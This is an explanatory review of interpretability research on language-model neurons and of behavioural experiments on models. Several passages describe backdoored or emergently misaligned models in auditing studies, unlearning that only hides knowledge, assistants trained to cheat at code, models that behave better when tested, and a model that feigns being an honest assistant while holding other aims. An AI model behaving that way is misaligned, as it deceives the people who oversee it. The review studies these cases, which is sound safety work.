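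Four days after DeepMind's announcement, Leo Gao of OpenAI, writing in a personal capacity, defended the older goal of full understanding in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. He compares pragmatic methods to debugging a program by having it print messages, each of which gives only a little information. He compares full understanding to using a debugger, which can show at once that several assumptions were wrong. He also expects future AI to differ a lot from today's, so he thinks it is important to know why a safety method works, or at least to get a warning before it stops working.

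Gao disagrees that ambitious work lacks feedback. Researchers can replace a model's activations with ones simulated from their explanations and measure how much worse the model performs. By his account, every existing technique scores zero on the strictest tests of this kind, so researchers have to use weaker tests for now. He also points to progress on circuits. The 2022 explanation of how GPT-2 picks "Mary" over "John" needed more than two dozen attention heads with 64 channels each, or over 1,500 channels. His team has explained behaviours of similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons, but in new models that it had trained to be easier to interpret. Gao thinks the techniques could probably extend to existing models.

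A critic in the discussion of Gao's post replied that full understanding is unattainable, because models absorb much of the world's detail and no person can hold it all. The critic added that answering even one question with certainty would require ruling out hidden structure elsewhere in the model that changes the answer, and asked why the goal should be called ambitious if it is only to be more confident than simpler methods allow. Potts, who is more patient, writes that DeepMind's team gave complete reverse-engineering about four years, when one might expect it to take 40 or 400. In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, he argues that networks should be easier to understand than living things, because people built them, and that biologists have not given up on understanding living things.

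Some critics fear that judging interpretability by tasks will crowd out understanding. Yogesh, in *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* (2026), describes two scoreboards, one for learning how a model works and one for improving some measure of its behaviour. Research on internals takes more resources than prompting but has to compete with it on the second scoreboard, so the projects that survive are those that improved a measure. A commenter on Google DeepMind's post made a related point about curiosity, asking readers to imagine Newton or Darwin trying to predict the practical effects of theories they had not yet invented. The DeepMind team concedes that undirected research may produce the biggest breakthroughs and wants part of the field to pursue it, but thinks too many researchers already do.

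The worry seems justified if the only test is whether a method beats prompting, since a correct account of a circuit might fail that test for years. But under DeepMind's proposal, a surprising prediction that comes true also counts, and a researcher who understands something should usually be able to make one. Without an outside test, the field would have to rely on explained variance and readable labels, which can both look good even when an autoencoder has missed most of the features or the network has learned nothing.

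Ambitious interpretability work has continued, partly with units other than learned features. In 2026 Goodfire published a method that splits a language model's parameters, rather than its activations, into simple pieces. Bushnaq had similarly recommended finding the circuits first, then inferring the features from what the circuits read and write. Other groups went back to studying neurons, which requires no second network and leaves no reconstruction error.

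## Measurements of single neurons in language models

Researchers had good reasons to give up on single neurons. In 2023, Steven Bills and colleagues at OpenAI used one language model to describe the neurons of another. Cammarata, who started the project, reports that about 1.7 percent of the neurons were interpretable by its most generous measure. That year, Trenton Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic rated the neurons of a one-layer model from 0 to 14 in *Towards Monosemanticity*. The median neuron scored 0, meaning the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about it.

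Low scores like these can come from the neurons or from the tools used to study them. Cammarata, now at Goodfire, argued in his October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the tools were largely responsible. He wrote that people can now understand most neurons in current models, and that the field misread its best evidence for superposition.

### Recursive generalisation

If superposition makes neurons polysemantic, the meanings that share a neuron are close to arbitrary, so knowing one gives no clue to the others. Cammarata proposes a rival explanation, which he calls recursive generalisation. A neuron starts with one meaning and acquires others related to what it already detects. One neuron first detected "iy", then also "diy", and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the first and last meanings would call the neuron polysemantic.

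Part of Cammarata's case is a new interpretation of the cat-and-car neuron, which he and Olah's group had made famous in *Zoom In* (2020). According to *推翻一切！* (高, 2026), a Chinese-language report on the essay, his team now thinks the neuron detects V shapes. Pointed fox faces, flames, car fronts and the jets of water from a fireboat all activate it, while round faces, balls and wheels suppress it. *Zoom In* had ruled out a shared shape because images optimised to excite the neuron contained whiskers and fur. Cammarata's team attributes these to the optimisation, because InceptionV1 had trained on so many pictures of cats and dogs that a search for the highest possible activation tended to add animal features. The V shape emerged when the team kept the search close to the activations of real pictures and also looked at what suppressed the neuron.

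*Zoom In* also described a circuit in which a car detector seemed to spread its signal over a group of dog neurons. The paper interpreted this as the network storing the car signal in those neurons so that later neurons could recover it from the combination. Cammarata now reports that nothing reads that combination. After tracing and ablating the connections, his team concluded that the "dog" neurons detect symmetrical objects facing the camera, of which dogs were the most common example in the training pictures. The neurons pass their signal on to circuits for both cars and dogs. Cammarata writes that he never saw another circuit of this kind and knows of no other published example.

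These readings are plausible, but with enough steps, someone could probably connect almost any two concepts. In one illustration of recursive generalisation, a neuron for canola flowers extends to yellow things, then to round things, to dogs in fields of flowers, and eventually to broccoli. A control experiment would mix examples from unrelated neurons and check how often people still find a path between them. Training records would be better evidence, because recursive generalisation predicts that "iy" comes before "diy". Cammarata says he has watched neurons grow over training and that the pattern holds everywhere he has looked.

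He also tried to force a network into superposition. As 高 describes it, his team cut an early layer of InceptionV1 from 480 neurons to 10 and retrained the network from scratch. If a shortage of neurons leads to superposition, each of the 10 should have responded to a mix of unrelated things. Instead, all 10 were interpretable, and each covered more than one of the original neurons had. One neuron for curves and rings replaced ten that had each detected curves at a different angle.

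This result is weaker evidence against superposition than it seems, because the superposition hypothesis wouldn't predict much overlap in this layer either. In the toy models used to argue for superposition, directions overlapped only when features were rare, and curves and circles appear in almost every photograph.

Rarer concepts are a better test. Cammarata trained updated versions of the whole network over a 300-fold range of sizes. The small ones had a single neuron for cars, while the large ones had neurons for many kinds of car. Improvements to the architecture alone, with the original size and training data, made 99 to 100 percent of the neurons in the last layer easy to interpret. He had found almost no such neurons in the original.

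Even if he is right about neurons, there may still be a lot of superposition in the residual stream. Polysemantic neurons don't prove superposition either, because they have other possible causes. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* gives three, including features that a network represents non-linearly. The dispute is therefore about why particular neurons respond to several things, and the answer could differ between networks.

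### Counting a neuron's jobs

Cammarata's most quoted figures come from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba. He counts a neuron's positive and negative activations separately, as two "poles". He estimates that about 90 percent of poles have one main job, often with minor related ones. About 7 percent have two related jobs, and he doesn't yet understand the remaining 2 to 4 percent.

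Counting poles makes neurons look simpler than counting whole neurons would. If the two poles were independent, 0.9 × 0.9 = 81 percent of neurons would have one main function at each pole, and most of those neurons would have two functions in total. The two functions need not interfere with each other, because the poles have opposite effects on the residual stream.

The figures also depend on what counts as one job. One neuron's strongest activations occur in text about the Titanic, but weaker ones occur in text about other voyages, steam engines and other technology of the time. An auditor who includes the weak activations will count more jobs, unless they accept "sea travel in the age of steam" as a single job. Some apparent extra jobs are labelling errors. The Titanic neuron often predicts that the next word is "boat", which the labelling tool missed because it only used the preceding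 text.

In the sets Cammarata has examined more closely, about 97 percent of neurons were free of arbitrary mixtures when he considered only strong activations. He calls these samples relatively small and advises against treating the number as precise. He kept one in the essay because early reviewers felt lost without it. His rough estimate is still so far above the 2023 scores that a different threshold probably wouldn't account for the difference. But the estimate and the scores come from different models and tests, so comparing them can't show how much of the improvement comes from the neurons themselves.

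### Which activations matter

If people can read only strong activations, it matters whether weak ones do anything. Tigges and colleagues, also at Goodfire, tested this in November 2026 on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Its feed-forward layers contain many separate groups of neurons, called experts, and a component called a router picks a few experts for each token. For every token, the researchers kept the 7.8 percent of expert neurons with the strongest activations and set the rest to zero. This raised the model's loss by 2.9 percent.

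The model still needs the other neurons, because a different 7.8 percent are strongly active on the next token. The 2.9 percent rise in loss is also not negligible. If doubling the training compute lowers a model's loss by about 3 percent, the ablation is roughly equivalent to halving the compute. This is still much less than the tenfold to hundredfold loss of compute that Bushnaq estimated for most sparse autoencoders. But the 2.9 percent is an average, and weak activations could matter a great deal for a few unusual prompts.

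inneratom-ai repeated the test on 23 open models with between 270 million and 35 billion parameters. They fixed the permitted rise in loss at the same 2.9 percent and measured how many neurons each model had to keep. In all four families of dense models, which have no experts, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9 to 21.5 percent. But the largest Gemma 3 has 36 times as many neurons as the smallest, so the number it needed for each token still rose about twentyfold.

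| Model family | Parameters | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

Even if every neuron had a perfect ten-word description, a full account of how the largest Gemma 3 model processes one token would run to almost 3 million words, so researchers would have to select the neurons that matter to their question.

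The Goodfire figure also looks less impressive when all the neurons are counted. Goodfire left the model's shared expert untouched, although it is active for every token. inneratom-ai calculate that, with the shared expert included, the model kept about 18 percent of its active neurons under Goodfire's rule. When they ranked all the neurons together, the model needed 12 percent.

inneratom-ai is also concerned about the router's effect on these measurements. In two mixture-of-experts models, expert neurons seemed unusually selective, but only on the tokens the router sent them. When inneratom-ai grouped the same tokens with a standard clustering method, the neurons looked almost as selective. Much of the apparent selectivity in these two models therefore came from sorting the tokens beforehand. They have not yet tried this on Goodfire's model, where the choice of expert depends much less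 on what the token is, so the result may not carry over.

### Modes and descriptions

Tigges and colleagues judged a neuron's function mainly by tracing which earlier neurons drive it and which later neurons use its output in different contexts, rather than by whether the texts that activate it resemble one another. Each trace gave them a small circuit around the neuron. They grouped similar circuits into "modes", each of which represents one thing the neuron does in the network.

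Most neurons had only one mode, or one that accounted for the vast majority of their effect. One neuron, for example, is mainly about Colorado but has a rare mode for tornadoes. When a neuron had more than one important mode, it had only a few. The researchers did consider some neurons genuinely polysemantic.

This defines a neuron by its functional role, as AI psychologists define beliefs and goals. Work on top-activating texts relies only on what a neuron correlates with (Chalmers's information principle), whereas Goodfire's researchers also ask what it causes (his use principle). A neuron can satisfy one principle but not the other, so part of the progress since 2023 comes from asking a different question. The new question is probably better for understanding how the network works, because two texts that seem unrelated to a person may require the same step in a computation.

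The team then had AI agents experiment on neurons and write descriptions of them, which it tested in several ways. In the detection test, a judge model used a description to predict whether the neuron would fire in a given passage. It was right 95 percent of the time when the comparison passages were random text. This is a fairly easy test because random text is rarely about the same subject as the neuron. For a Colorado neuron, even a description as loose as "places in the western United States" would do well against random text, but passages about Utah would be harder.

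The simulation test was more demanding. The researchers ablated a neuron, which made the model's predictions worse, and then replaced its activations with values that a model had guessed from the description, token by token. For strong activations, this reversed 73 percent of the damage that could be reversed. For example, if ablation raises the loss by 0.010 and at most 0.008 of that can be reversed, a score of 73 percent means a recovery of about 0.0058, or 58 percent of the full damage. That is a substantial amount for a short description, but the description still misses much of the neuron's behaviour.

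The agents also used the descriptions to write new passages, and these made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. This is good evidence that the descriptions avoid the problem in the BERT study, where labels based on one dataset failed on another, because a label that only fits its dataset is unlikely to lead to such passages. But a neuron may also respond to something its description misses. For example, an agent that knew only that a neuron responds to Colorado could write a passage that activates it strongly without discovering that it also responds to tornadoes.

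### What neurons write

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026), working in a fellowship programme at Anthropic, asked what a neuron's output vector represents in the model, since that vector never changes. They read it with a technique from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026), which finds the concepts that a model is ready to put into words at a given point.

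One of their examples is a neuron in layer 28 of Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta. It is active in a prompt about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and in another about the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron is polysemantic if judged by these inputs, but its output has a single function, which is to add "John". An automated description of what activates the neuron doesn't mention the name.

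The example shows how much a description can miss if it covers only a neuron's inputs, but it comes from near the end of a 32-layer model, where the next word is almost settled. The shared word "John" is enough to explain why one neuron responds to both the program and the evangelist. A full description of the neuron needs both its inputs and its outputs, because someone who knew only that it writes "John" couldn't say when it would do so.

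Shone and Dunlap use neurons' outputs to answer three common objections to interpreting single neurons. The first is that a neuron mixes unrelated things. In the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1 percent of the time or less. However, the technique looks for concepts the model can verbalise, so it could easily miss part of an output vector that does something with no name.

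When researchers moved neurons' outputs to other layers, the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of the network. This is evidence against another objection, that representations change from layer to layer, so the same vector could mean one thing in layer 10 and another in layer 20. If this result holds generally, researchers can follow a concept through a model without translating it at every layer.

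Finally, critics point out that models seem to spread facts over many neurons. Shone and Dunlap agree, because they usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong. But most of those neurons represented concepts related to the fact, and they take this to mean that people can read a fact even when it has no single location. The need to change many neurons fits the earlier finding that other parts of a network often compensate for an ablated one. It is also a reason not to speak of "the neuron for" a fact.

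### Detection, steering and auditing

In Part 2 of their work, Shone and Dunlap tested whether neurons with interpretable functions are useful for several safety tasks. A Claude agent or a simple similarity search chose the neurons without training or labelled examples, using the passages that activate them most strongly, their automated descriptions and the concepts they write.

The neurons generally detected harmful text better than searches for keywords or similar passages did, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Google DeepMind's team had found much the same with sparse autoencoders, which also did worse than a plain linear probe. It therefore makes sense to train a classifier when good labels are available. Neurons seem more useful when there are no labels, for instance because the harmful behaviour is new.

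Steering went better, with the addition of a neuron's output vector changing a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods did. This is useful in practice, but it doesn't show that the neuron normally produces the behaviour. With hundreds of thousands of vectors to choose from, one may well point in a useful direction, whatever its usual role.

In their auditing experiments, Shone and Dunlap studied models that researchers had finetuned to have hidden traits, comparing each neuron with its counterpart in the original model. Some models had backdoors, meaning behaviours that appear only after a certain trigger. Others had become broadly misaligned after narrow training on bad examples, or had picked up a trait from training data that seemed unrelated to it. The comparison helped an auditor find the hidden behaviours and showed that finetuning reuses functions that neurons already had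 in the original model.

Shone and Dunlap also built auditing methods that find such behaviour from the weights, without first finding a backdoor's trigger. The main limitation is that the auditor needs the original model for comparison. A trait the model acquired before finetuning wouldn't show up as a difference.

They also studied "unlearning", further training meant to make a model forget dangerous knowledge. They used public models that other researchers had trained to forget cybersecurity material from WMDP, a benchmark of hazardous knowledge. A model does worse on the benchmark's questions after unlearning, but test scores alone can't show whether the knowledge is gone or merely out of reach. The neuron measurements suggested that most methods hide the knowledge. Where unlearning carried over to new questions, it seemed to work through something like a backdoor.

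### Pushing every neuron in a model

The *Neuron Persona Library* is a website that records how Qwen3-8B, a smaller model from Alibaba, answers "Who are you?" when a single neuron is pushed up or down. It covers both directions for all 442,368 neurons, giving 884,736 replies. The model normally answers that it is Qwen, a language model from Alibaba Cloud. In 34,220 replies, or 3.9 percent, it said it was someone or something other than an AI. With neuron 271 of layer 7 pushed up, for example, it said it was a smallpox virus. Another 35,074 replies were off topic.

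The pushes were very strong. The creators added the neuron's output vector w to the residual stream h after the neuron's layer:

h ← h + c·w, where c = ±α·r/‖w‖

Here r is the typical length of the residual stream at that layer, and α sets the strength of the push. Dividing by the length of w gives every push the length α·r, however weak the neuron usually is. They started at α = 1.25, tried 1, 0.75 and 0.5 if the reply was incoherent, and kept the coherent reply with the largest α.

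Suppose the residual stream has a length of 100 and the push is at right angles to it. At full strength, the push has a length of 125, so their sum has a length of √(100² + 125²) ≈ 160. This sum has a cosine similarity of 125/160 = 0.78 to the neuron's vector and only 100/160 = 0.62 to the original activations. A single neuron, one of 12,288 in its layer, presumably contributes far less than this in ordinary use.

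The experiment shows that one fixed vector can be enough to replace the assistant's description of itself with a coherent alternative. It doesn't show that the model stores a smallpox character in neuron 271, because the neuron may simply write something related to smallpox, which the model turns into an identity because it was asked for one. It also doesn't show that the neuron contributes to the normal assistant persona. Finding neurons that do would require ablating them at their natural strength and checking whether the assistant's character changes.

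A persona also involves much more than a name, and one reply can't show whether the self-described virus would be dishonest, refuse different requests or still call itself a virus ten questions later. Researchers who study such traits usually work with directions across many neurons. The most useful addition to the library would be a set of random vectors of the same length. If these also produced new identities 3.9 percent of the time, the result would come from strong pushes in general and have little to do with neurons.

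The replies are reasonably reliable, but under strong pushes about a third of them change when the same prompts run in a different batch. When 580 clear personas were rerun in three batch layouts, 536 reproduced. A Claude model sorted all the replies into categories, and no person has checked its labels.

### From described neurons to explained behaviour

To explain a behaviour, researchers must find which neurons matter to it and how they work together. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026), from the research organisation Transluce, provides the best evidence that this is possible with ordinary neurons. The team studied how Llama 3.1 8B makes verbs agree with their subjects. After "The athlete that the managers", for example, the model should prefer "like" to "likes".

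They measured how much higher the model scores the right verb than the wrong one, then checked how much of this preference a small circuit preserves when every other neuron is fixed at its average activation. The measure is

faithfulness = (preference with the circuit alone − preference with everything ablated) / (preference of the whole model − preference with everything ablated)

If the whole model prefers the right verb by 4 points, the fully ablated model by 0 and the circuit by 3.8, faithfulness is 3.8/4 = 0.95. The researchers also ablated only the circuit, which should destroy the preference if the circuit is complete. About 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect results on both measures. The model has about 459,000 neurons, and in the figure of 200, the same neuron at two tokens is counted twice.

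The neuron circuits were about as small as circuits built from autoencoder features. Earlier comparisons had made neurons look much worse, partly because they used the feed-forward layer's output to the residual stream, whose individual axes have no special status. When Arora's team used the neurons' own activations, the circuits became about 100 times smaller. A better method for estimating each neuron's effect closed the rest of the gap. The team also studied questions that lead from a city to its state and then to the state's capital. They found small groups of neurons for the separate steps, and steering these groups changed the answer.

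The method depends on these tasks being narrow. Subject-verb agreement comes down to a choice between two words, so researchers can score every neuron by its effect on that choice. Flattery and a tendency to behave better during tests have no such pair of words. They unfold over whole conversations, and researchers have to define them before scoring any neuron. The circuit for choosing between "like" and "likes" has 200 units, which gives some idea of how large the circuit for a complex behaviour might be.

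This gap probably explains why experts disagree so strongly about the same results. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that people understand less than 0.01 percent of a leading model's inner workings. That doesn't have to conflict with Cammarata's 90 percent, since a person could know 90 percent of the words in a foreign language and still be unable to follow a legal argument in it. Potts considers the essay little more than a hunch that makes none of the underlying problems easier, and Nanda finds it interesting but doesn't think it changes the big picture much. Cammarata says that some readers have taken his claims too far and that how much combinations of neurons matter is still an open question.

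Attention layers also have no neurons in this sense, so neurons make up only part of a transformer. In Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico*, Dan Balsam, Goodfire's chief technology officer, predicts that researchers will need more than one tool. He considers feed-forward layers fairly easy to study already, but expects attention and the residual stream to require other methods.

Goodfire has a financial interest in how people receive this work. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reports that OpenAI held talks with the company about an acquisition or partnership, and that OpenAI's chief executive was particularly interested in Cammarata's research. The studies from Transluce and Anthropic's fellowship programme make it unlikely that the general finding is just a result of one company's enthusiasm. But they didn't measure the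 share of neurons with one job, so the 90 percent figure still depends on Goodfire's own audits. inneratom-ai have announced a labelling study to test that figure.

The choice of text could matter as much as the choice of neurons. testingthewaters (2026) points out in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* that people wanted interpretability to help them anticipate surprising behaviour, but a description may work well only on familiar kinds of text. The post calls for tests on random gibberish, jailbreaks, strange tokens that make models malfunction, and new patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt itself. It also proposes judging any explanation by whether it helps someone predict the model's behaviour better than reading the prompt alone would. The Colorado neuron would often fail this test, since anyone can see that a text is about Colorado. The neurons that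 revealed hidden knowledge after unlearning would be much more likely to pass, because the prompt doesn't show whether the model still contains that knowledge.

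## Behavioural experiments on language models

Researchers can also test an explanation of a model without looking at its neurons. They predict how the model will answer certain questions if the explanation is right, then ask it those questions. AI psychology relies mostly on this method, which it took from experimental psychology.

### How an experiment works

An experiment starts from a hypothesis about a hidden variable, something no one can observe directly, such as an ability, a strategy or a disposition. *Machine Psychology* gives the logical form: if the model has X, it should do Y in this situation, and otherwise it should do Z. Suppose the hypothesis is that a model tends to agree with whatever the user seems to believe. A researcher could show it the same paper many times and ask either "Is this a good paper?" or "This is a good paper, right?" If the second question gets more yes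 answers, the difference must come from the wording, because nothing else changed. *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (2026) studies the effect of such tag questions on 106 models. It counts a reply as agreement if it opens with a word like "yes", "sure" or "absolutely", as rejection if it opens with one like "no" or "nope", and otherwise as hedging.

A model usually picks its tokens partly at random, so the same prompt can produce different answers, and a single answer proves little. If the model says yes with probability p, the share of yes answers in n samples has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n). For p = 0.5, that is about 7 percentage points with 50 samples and about 2 with 500. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (2026) describes 50 runs per model across ten versions of the task, and a comparison with data from people. Researchers can get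 nearly the same answer every time by setting the temperature, which controls the randomness, to zero, but then they don't learn how likely the other answers were.

When a model passes a test for some ability, researchers still need controls to rule out other explanations, and a model that fails may still have the ability. People make mistakes in sums they know how to do, so psychologists distinguish competence, what someone is able to do, from performance on a particular occasion. GPT-4 did badly on letter puzzles that used an altered alphabet, which seemed to show a general weakness in reasoning by analogy. *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models* (2024) suggests that the difficulty was in counting positions in the unfamiliar alphabet, which the puzzles required. Once GPT-4 could run code to do the counting, it solved them about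 as well as people.

A good hypothesis also has to predict a model's answers to new prompts, because a researcher can invent an explanation afterwards for almost any set of answers.

### What a model allows that a person does not

People remember earlier experiments, so a psychologist can never repeat one on the same person under exactly the same conditions. A language model normally starts each conversation without any memory of earlier ones, so anyone with a copy of the weights can replay a conversation exactly, or change one word in an earlier message and compare how the two versions continue. If a model gives illegal advice to a user who describes an emergency, for example, a researcher can make the user calmer, move the emergency to a city or shorten the story, and see which of these changes affect the advice.

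Developers can also save copies of a model during training, called checkpoints, and give the same test to each. In *The Personality Illusion*, Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) made a similar comparison between six small open models and versions of them further trained as assistants. On a standard self-report personality questionnaire, the assistant versions scored higher on openness and agreeableness and lower on neuroticism, and most of their scores varied less from run to run.

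Researchers lose some control over an experiment when they can reach a model only through a company's service. The company may change the model or add instructions that outsiders can't see. In the study of tag questions, 26 of the 45 models in one group could reason before answering, and whether they did so by default depended on the provider.

Another weakness of controlled experiments is that they test only what someone thought to test. An essay in the magazine Asterisk gives examples from animal research. Mid-20th-century behaviourists studied rats pressing levers, and their methods made more complicated behaviour hard to notice. Jane Goodall saw chimpanzees fish for termites with sticks in 1960 because she watched them in the wild. Some laboratory tests were also poorly suited to the animals. Gibbons ignored tools on the ground but readily used ones hanging from a branch, because their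 hands are made for swinging through trees. Elephants failed a self-recognition test because the mirrors were too small.

Some people study language models by talking to them for many hours without a fixed plan. Academics and amateurs both found that GPT-3 could solve word problems it had previously failed if the prompt ended with "Let's think step by step". The model could then use its own output as working space, so its earlier failures reflected how it was tested as much as what it could do.

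Observers tend to report surprising conversations and leave out dull ones, so a striking transcript is weak evidence of what a model usually does. It is more useful as a source of hypotheses. Researchers can move from observation to experiment unusually quickly with a language model, because they have a full record of the conversation and can change it at once.

### Predicting errors from the training objective

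Many experiments on models use tests designed for people, which may miss weaknesses that people don't have. *Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024) starts instead from the problem that language models learn to solve, predicting the next word of Internet text. This explanation, at Marr's computational level, led to predictions about tasks that seem unrelated to predicting text.

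Given an input, the model should look for the output that makes P(output | input) as large as possible. By Bayes' rule, that is the output with the largest value of

P(input | output) × P(output)

The first factor measures how well an output fits the input, and the second measures how common the output is as text. When a model counts the items in a list, only one answer fits, so the second factor shouldn't matter unless the model is unsure which answer that is.

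Suppose a list has 29 items, and the model's estimates of the first factor are 0.5 for "29" and 0.3 for "30". If "30" is three times as common in text, the products are 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 and 0.3 × 3 = 0.9, so the model wrongly answers 30. If the list has 30 items and the model is equally uncertain, with the two estimates swapped, the products are 0.3 and 1.5, so the model correctly answers 30.

GPT-4 behaved similarly, counting letters correctly 97 percent of the time when there were 30 but only 17 percent when there were 29. *Embers of Autoregression* (2023), the first version of the paper, reports using 30 lists of each length, so these figures correspond to 29 and 5 correct answers.

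Large numbers are generally rarer in text than small ones, and long lists are harder to count, so the team had to separate the effect of frequency from that of length. They chose the numbers up to 100 that are at least twice as common as their four closest neighbours, two on each side. Because each number is the average of its four neighbours, the common and uncommon numbers had the same average. The models were much more accurate on the common ones.

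The same reasoning predicts that models do better on tasks that often appear in text. It also predicts that the frequency of the input matters less than that of the output. These are some of GPT-4's results:

| Task | Likely or common case | Correct | Unlikely or rare case | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decode a cipher | The answer is an ordinary sentence | 51% | The answer is a jumble of words | 13% |
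| Reverse a list of words | The answer is an ordinary sentence | 97% | The answer is a jumble of words | 53% |
| Decode a cipher | Letters shifted by 3 | 76% | Letters shifted by 2 | 2% |
| Form an acronym | From first letters | 76% | From second letters | 3% |
| Calculate a function | (9/5)x + 32 | 33% | (7/5)x + 31 | 0% |

The common function in the last row converts Celsius to Fahrenheit. The third row, perhaps the most informative, uses ciphers that replace each letter with the letter a fixed number of places later in the alphabet. A person who can undo a shift of 3 can also undo a shift of 2, but a shift of 3 is far more common in text because Julius Caesar used it.

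GPT-4's mistakes were also of the expected kind, with common text replacing the correct answer. When a coded sentence ended in "a bridge of their owl", GPT-4 decoded the last word as "own". When it couldn't decode a cipher at all, and so had almost no information about the right answer, it sometimes produced a famous quotation, such as "To be, or not to be".

Some results fitted less well, such as GPT-4 doing better with shifts of 1 and 3 than with a shift of 13, which is by far the most common in Internet text. The frequency of the input also had inconsistent effects on counting, and GPT-4 was slightly better at counting emojis than letters. McCoy and colleagues point out that any system that models text statistically would probably favour likely answers, so their results don't show that next-word prediction in particular is the cause.

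The counting result has a rival explanation too. Round numbers are common in text because people like to round, and a system that estimated a list's length and rounded the result would also do better at 30 than at 29. The ciphers are stronger evidence because rounding can't explain why a shift of 3 is easier than a shift of 2.

### Tests on later models

GPT-4's scores are now out of date, but higher scores don't refute the predictions, which were that models would make more mistakes in rare cases than in common ones. A model that gets everything right doesn't test them. A model that still makes mistakes, but no more often in rare cases than in common ones, would be evidence against them.

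McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, repeated part of the work with o1, a model that OpenAI had trained to reason before answering. On the cipher, o1 got 92 percent right when the answer was most likely and 47 percent when it was least likely. It also did better on common tasks than on rare ones when the researchers made two of the tasks harder. For example, when all the words in a list began with "i", o1 sorted them into alphabetical order more reliably than into reverse order. This gap had seemed to close on the original tasks, but o1 was close to perfect on several of them.

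They also found that o1 formed acronyms almost perfectly from either first or second letters, but used far more tokens for second letters. Token counts can reveal differences in difficulty that accuracy does not, much as response times do in people. GPT-5 showed a similar pattern with short computer programs in *A Small-Scale System for Autoregressive Program Synthesis Enabling Controlled Experimentation* (2026). It used more tokens when the programs had an unexpected form, and did not solve them even when allowed more.

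Reasoning doesn't affect all models in the same way. *The Dog the Cat Chased Stumped the Model* (2025) tests whether models follow the structure of nested sentences or assume the most plausible meaning. On easy questions about complex sentences, reasoning raised a Claude model's score by 49 points for implausible sentences and 14 for plausible ones, so the model depended less on plausibility when it reasoned. Gemini and DeepSeek models gained more on the plausible sentences.

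*Sequential Enumeration in Large Language Models* (Hou, Zorzi and Testolin, 2025), a later study of counting, tested five models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, but only on multiples of 10, so it doesn't settle whether 29 is still harder than 30. The models did best when told to number the items or mark them in some way. Without such instructions, none counted systematically, although the GPT and Gemini models' answers were usually close. This is another case of competence without performance, and it suggests that the models were estimating.

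Studies of letter counting in words or strings point to other sources of error. In *Why Do Large Language Models (LLMs) Struggle to Count Letters?* (2024), errors barely correlated with how common a word was, but correlated at 0.45 to 0.72 with how many repeated letters it had. In *Counting Ability of Large Language Models and Impact of Tokenization* (2024), the rare letter z was easier for models to count than the common letter e. Both results concern the frequency of the input, which McCoy's group had expected to matter less, so they don't contradict the prediction about answers.

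A more direct test would measure a model's preference for certain answers when the input contains no evidence. *Revealing the Biases of Large Language Models By Inferring Prior Distributions* (2026) describes a way to do this with small Gemma and Llama models. The prompt presents a string of random letters as a shift cipher, and the model has to give the shift. Since the string encodes nothing, all 26 shifts (including zero) are equally good answers, and an unbiased model would choose each about 4 percent of the time. If McCoy's group are right, shifts such as 3 and 13 should come up much more often.

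### Accounts of a model's character

Most chatbot users deal with a character that is polite, refuses some requests and seems to have opinions. People who have observed such characters at length have proposed several accounts of what they are.

In 2023 Murray Shanahan and colleagues proposed that a chatbot is playing a role. On their account, the model keeps open every character that fits the conversation so far, rather than settling on one at the start. Their example is the game of twenty questions. A person who plays fairly chooses an object first and answers questions about it. A model may say it has chosen one, but if the user goes back and asks for the final answer again, it may name a different object that also fits all the earlier answers. This test requires replaying the conversation exactly, which is impossible with a human player.

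Jan Kulveit based his three-layer model, posted on LessWrong in December 2024, mainly on long conversations with Claude. The surface layer consists of stock reactions to certain cues, such as a standard refusal when a request contains an alarming word. The character layer beneath it is a fairly stable set of values and habits. The deepest layer is the underlying predictor, which can continue text in any voice and is much less like a person.

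Anthropic's persona selection model, from 2026, mainly describes how further training selects one character, the assistant, from the many a model can play. Each new training example is partly evidence about what sort of character would respond that way. If the examples show an assistant cheating at programming, the model may come to play a character who is dishonest in other ways too.

| Account | What it predicts | What would count against it |
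|---|---|---|
| Role play | Replays from the same point give different answers, each consistent with the conversation so far | The model has already fixed on one object, and names it in every replay |
| Three layers | Extra context easily changes stock reactions, while values hold up much longer | Stock refusals and deeper values give way equally easily |
| Persona selection | Training on one bad habit spreads to whatever else such a character would do | The habit stays isolated, or the model pursues the same hidden aim whichever character it plays |

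Emergent misalignment, in which narrow training on bad examples makes a language model behave badly in many other situations, supports the persona selection model. The accounts are largely compatible, because a language model could select a character in training, play it loosely in each conversation and also have stock reactions.

All three accounts are easy to fit to any behaviour after the fact, by saying that the model was playing a character who would do that or that a deeper layer had taken over. To make the accounts testable, researchers have to describe the character first and predict what it will do in a situation no one has tried. Underdetermination may remain even if the predictions are correct, because they could fit both a model that is the honest assistant it appears to be and one that has other aims and plays the assistant while doing so serves them.

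### Personality questionnaires

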